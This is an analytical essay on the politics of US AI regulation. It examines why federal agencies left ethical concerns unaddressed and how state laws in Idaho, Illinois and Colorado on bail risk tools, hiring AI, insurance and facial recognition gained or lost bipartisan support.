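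Party may also matter more for how legislators vote than for what they click on. The Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* summarises research by Parinandi, which found that partisan alignments help determine which states adopt AI policies for consumer protection and which adopt them for economic development. A Republican and a Democrat might both open an email about a wrongful arrest and then vote differently on a bill to restrict facial recognition.

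The Twitter study doesn't clearly contradict the experiment on ethics, because its data don't establish that Congress responded less to ethical messages than to economic ones. Even if Congress did respond less to ethical messages, state legislators could behave differently. The emails came from one identifiable organisation that offered help with an unfamiliar subject, while the tweets came from many people, most of whom had no connection to any particular politician. A member of Congress who tweets about AI also takes a public position that supporters and opponents can see, whereas a state legislator who signs up for a webinar only agrees to listen.

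## Why some ethical concerns became policy and others stalled

Federal agencies often named ethical problems with AI but proposed little to solve them. In his 2023 paper, Schiff offers three explanations, which he calls preliminary because the documents show what agencies wrote but not why. He and two co-authors later studied AI bills in state legislatures, where the drafts, testimony and votes are public. Legislatures work differently from federal agencies, so the state cases can illustrate his explanations but can't confirm them.

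### Schiff's explanations of the federal pattern

Some ethical aims lack a workable technical remedy. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology reported broad agreement that AI standards should reflect ethical concerns, but added that "it is not clear how that should be done". Schiff thinks concerns that seem to have a technical fix, such as privacy, had an advantage. An agency can improve privacy by telling engineers to store less data, but it has no comparable instruction for making society more equal.

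Other aims go beyond what American policymakers will accept. Agencies regularly proposed training workers for an economy with more AI, but rarely proposed redistributive taxes or a stronger safety net. The government has collected taxes and paid benefits for generations, so a lack of know-how can't explain this. In most cases, though, it is hard to tell whether policymakers lack a remedy or don't want one, because an agency that dislikes a fairness standard can always say the science isn't ready.

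Agencies also narrow broad aims to their usual tasks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration knows how to regulate the safety and cybersecurity of self-driving cars, but reducing inequality is not its job. The armed forces interpreted ethics in terms of issues such as civilian casualties and whether operators can trust an autonomous weapon. Schiff found tentative support for this explanation when he compared government-wide documents with those from single agencies.

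Weak entrepreneurship and a failure to join the streams are not the only possible explanations Schiff offers, since the balance of interest groups may also have favoured the traditional approach. The influence of interest groups is hard to separate from the explanation about values, because officials will soon see a proposal as unacceptable if powerful companies oppose it.

Schiff's more hopeful reading is that an ethical demand may have to become a technical routine before anyone acts on it. He therefore advises advocates to devise workable remedies for particular sectors, take them to the responsible agencies, and get social aims written into the standards and impact assessments that officials already want. He cites NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, as a sign that officials are willing. He thinks deeper reforms may require years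 of persuasion, new decision-makers or an unprecedented crisis.

### What state legislators accepted

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) combined a survey of state legislators with case studies of state AI laws. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The offices that replied were probably more interested in AI than those that didn't.

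The survey asked legislators to choose between two statements, one that AI has tremendous benefits for innovation and risks that are fairly easy to address, and the other that its social and ethical risks are a major concern. About 73% of legislators chose the second (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans), and 65% of legislators wanted to start regulating AI now instead of waiting.

The parties disagreed about how government should oversee AI. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Most other Republicans wanted government to monitor companies and offer incentives without formal rules. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's own AI expertise.

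The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. From sampling error alone, the true gap on formal regulation, measured at 29 points, could be anywhere from about 11 to 46 points. The gap on ethical risks, measured at six points, could be as large as 22 points or could be reversed. The survey therefore shows a real disagreement about regulation among the kind of offices that replied, but doesn't establish that the parties agreed about ethics.

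Agreement also broke down when the questions became specific. Half of the Democrats thought the risks of police AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans, though the two parties gave nearly the same answers on self-driving cars.

### How Idaho dropped its test for bias

American courts often release defendants before trial on bail, a sum they lose if they fail to return. Many can't afford it and pay a bail company to guarantee the sum. A pretrial risk assessment tool scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime, using factors such as age and past convictions. Reformers hoped that judges would use these scores to release low-risk defendants without requiring money. Bail companies would then lose customers.

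Greg Chaney, a Republican in the Idaho House, took up the issue of criminal risk-assessment tools after hearing news reports that they could be biased, according to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*. The reports influenced Chaney, although federal agencies rarely mentioned such reports in their documents. He worked with a Democratic senator, Cherie Buckner-Webb, and the local television station covered their proposal under the headline *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment*.

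The original text of the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) barred public bodies in the state from using a tool until someone had shown it to be "free of bias". The tool had to "predict successfully at the same rate" for people inside and outside every legally protected class, with balanced error rates. Its builders also had to make their data and methods public.

This test would have been very hard to apply. Suppose a tool labels as high-risk 80% of the people who would miss court or reoffend, and 20% of those who would not. In a group of 100 defendants, 50 of whom would miss court or reoffend, it labels 50 people high-risk, 40 of them correctly. In another group of 100, only 20 of whom would miss court or reoffend, it labels 32 people high-risk, 16 of them correctly. The tool has the same error rates in both groups and classifies 80 people correctly in each, but its high-risk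 label is right 80% of the time in the first group and only half the time in the second.

Whether this tool predicts "at the same rate" depends on which of these figures is compared, and the bill didn't specify one. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool can't equalise all of these figures across the groups. Protected classes also include religion and disability, and a county court may have no data on either.

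At the committee hearing, a Republican legislator named Hartgen denied that the tools were biased in the way supporters described. Mark Manweiler, who represented Idaho's criminal defence lawyers, objected that the bail system already treated poor defendants unfairly, and that the bill would let a theoretical problem with algorithms block a reform that might help them. Chaney and his allies then began to stress transparency, arguing that nobody could see how much weight a tool gave to each factor.

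The bill narrowly passed the committee. On the House floor, Chaney moved the Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), which replaced the whole text and left out the test for bias, so neither chamber held a final vote on the original. According to the legislature's voting record, the House passed the new version 66 to 2, with Hartgen in favour. The Senate amended it again and passed it 33 to 0, and the House approved the final version 60 to 0.

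Other parts of the bill became stronger. The version that became law, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), gives defendants the right to see the calculations behind their own scores. It also extends the limit on trade-secret claims from criminal cases to civil ones. Chaney told MuckRock that he would rather lose the tools than use biased ones, and hoped that outsiders could now find and challenge any bias.

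The Idaho law illustrates both the feasibility problem and Schiff's hopeful reading. Legislators replaced a moral requirement that they couldn't easily define with a disclosure duty that courts could enforce. But the law doesn't require anyone to look for bias, or stop a county from using a tool found to be biased. Whether the replacement was worthwhile depends on what researchers and defence lawyers did with the data, which Jacobson and colleagues did not study.

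### The bail industry's part

Jeff Clayton, who directed the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, was central to drafting and amending the bill. He also defended it in a 2019 JURIST commentary, *The Black Box of Bail Algorithms*. Clayton blamed secrecy about the tools on "the murky world of corporate self-interest", but did not discuss what the coalition's members stood to lose from them. On 14 March he praised the bill for requiring algorithms to be free of bias, although the House had removed that requirement on 27 February.

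Jacobson and colleagues call such businesses "disrupted industries". They have lobbyists and long-standing contacts, and Republicans who normally resist regulation may listen when an established business asks for it. The bail industry would have wanted limits on these tools even if they had been perfectly fair, which illustrates Kingdon's idea that people attach a solution they already want to whatever problem is available.

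Groups also supported the bill for very different reasons. In *2019 -- HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019), the ACLU of Idaho supported restrictions because of racial bias. In *House Bill 118*, Haunschild (2019) rated the bill favourably for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group, because it would give the public more access to government information.

Jacobson and colleagues argue that talk of bias tends to divide the parties, but Idaho is weak evidence for this. A Republican and a Democrat championed the bill while its stated purpose was still to prevent bias. The critics Jacobson and colleagues quote, a Republican and a spokesman for defence lawyers, do not suggest a partisan split either.

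### Illinois and Colorado

The study lists 19 state AI laws from 2019 to 2022, only six of which were regulatory. Jacobson and colleagues examined five of the six, treating the two Illinois laws as one case.

| Law | Main requirement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the data behind bail risk tools | Unanimous in the final votes |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent before AI reviews an applicant's video interview | Both parties |
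| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race from employers that let AI alone choose whom to meet in person | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers to test their systems for discrimination and report the results | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on buying facial recognition for police and public schools, with interim rules | Republicans divided |

In Illinois, the 2019 law required little of employers, and the state Chamber of Commerce registered its support. The 2021 amendment required a little more and addressed race. Mary Flowers, a Democrat, worried that requiring only notice would give employers an excuse to use AI without addressing discrimination. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that agreement on such mild measures is often a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept them as a first step and Republicans may accept them to prevent further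 steps.

The two Colorado laws don't fit the idea that Republicans will accept mild rules and reject strict ones. According to Jacobson and colleagues, Republicans opposed the insurance law even though it relied on companies to test themselves and had no enforcement. Some Republicans, including vocal opponents of that law, voted for the facial recognition law, which stopped purchases altogether.

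The witnesses on the two bills differed greatly. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the insurance bill or asked for major exemptions, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security trade association and one from Clearview AI, a young company that sells the technology. The association of police chiefs also favoured a pause on buying more of it.

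This gives some support to the idea that the balance of interest groups matters, which Schiff couldn't examine in the federal documents. Insurers had money at stake and were well organised. In the facial recognition debate, the companies selling the product had few allies and their customers disagreed among themselves. But one bill regulated private companies and the other regulated public bodies, so two votes can't show which difference mattered.

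### Partisan triggers and subsystem shopping

Jacobson and colleagues describe four partisan triggers, features of a debate that can make legislators fall back on party loyalty:

- How people define the problem. Secret algorithms worried both parties, whereas racial discrimination brought up an older dispute.
- The policy tool. Notice to consumers is easier for Republicans to accept than new government powers.
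- Who takes part. Legislators from both parties said they would listen to academics on AI ethics, but Republicans gave much more weight to companies than Democrats did.
- The policy subsystem, meaning the officials, interest groups and settled ideas that surround an area such as insurance or policing. A bill placed in a divided area is likely to inherit the division.

AI could fit into many policy subsystems and in these years had none of its own. A policy entrepreneur could therefore choose the subsystem where a proposal had the best chance, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping". This means choosing what the issue is about, whereas the older term "venue shopping" means choosing which institution to approach, such as a court after a legislature has rejected the cause.

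Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so the debate was less about crime. In Idaho, Chaney held up a mobile phone and warned that people were getting used to technology that violated their rights. An ACLU representative reminded the committee of a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions, and some earlier opponents became more interested. In Kingdon's terms, the lawsuit was feedback from an existing programme, and raising it shifted the debate from bail to how the state uses computers.

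Subsystem shopping is a useful idea, but there is limited evidence that the people involved did it on purpose. The researchers worked mainly from bills, votes and hearings, which don't reveal intentions. Colorado's sponsors may have included schools simply because schools were buying the technology. In Idaho only the arguments moved to another subsystem, since the bill still amended the state's criminal procedure law and went through the judiciary committees.

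Studying only laws that passed creates a larger problem. If talk of racial bias usually stops a bill from passing, the most important examples are missing, and the five laws that remain could make bipartisanship look easier than it was. With four triggers and only five laws, a researcher could also find a trigger that fits almost any result. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge the limits of studying enacted bills, but argue that how parties divided over them can suggest what happened to the bills that failed.

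### Whether the window for bipartisan action narrowed

Jacobson and colleagues believe bipartisan action became harder after 2022. Advocates had tied AI to subjects on which the parties already had positions, developers' lobbying had become more organised, and mild early laws had led to proposals for stricter ones. As the risks became more familiar, legislators also had less reason to defer to academics.

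This is an argument, not a measured result, because the study's survey and cases end in 2022. The cases don't show a steady decline, since Colorado's party-line vote came a year before its more bipartisan one. They also come from a very early period. *Regulating AI* (2026) reports that the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024.

Other research confirms that the parties differ, but provides less evidence on whether they have moved apart. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, found that Democrats and liberals were more likely to support consumer protection bills on AI. They also found less AI policymaking in states where unemployment and inflation were rising, an influence not among the four triggers. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*,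 an analysis of bills from 43 states in 2023 and 2024, describes Republicans as generally preferring minimal regulation and Democrats as favouring rules with ethical safeguards.

The conflict over who may regulate AI has become more partisan. In 2025 congressional Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, as the R Street Institute reported. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) notes that two attempts in Congress to override state laws had failed by spring 2026, and that the White House was still pressing for a national standard and attacking "woke" state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. That act, passed in 2024, requires developers and users of high-risk AI systems to guard against discrimination. The attack fits the researchers' point that party loyalties take over when the issue is discrimination.

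Pressure from Washington has also divided Republicans. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, promoted limits on AI's use of people's names and likenesses, while the Republican speaker of the state House preferred to leave the matter to federal regulators.

The best recent figures don't show a continuing decline. Sponsors from both parties backed 32% of the state AI laws enacted in 2025 and 31% of those enacted in 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). But the share fell from 11% to 7% when counting only primary sponsors. Lawmakers from the two parties were also increasingly working on the same topics, according to the same analysis. Without comparable figures for 2019 to 2022, these data don't show how much the window had narrowed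 before 2025.

The change seems to depend on the subject. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists bills on catastrophic risks from advanced AI in Republican-led Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah and in Democratic-led Illinois and Massachusetts. Introducing a bill takes very little support, but these bills suggest that interest in the subject isn't yet confined to one party.

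Broad rules against algorithmic discrimination have had a harder time. New York's Senate passed a bill in 2026 that would require independent audits of high-risk systems, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). A group convened by Colorado's governor proposed replacing the state's AI Act, as DU CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026) reports. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025, and the law the state adopted a year later only orders a study of whether independent organisations could assess AI systems.
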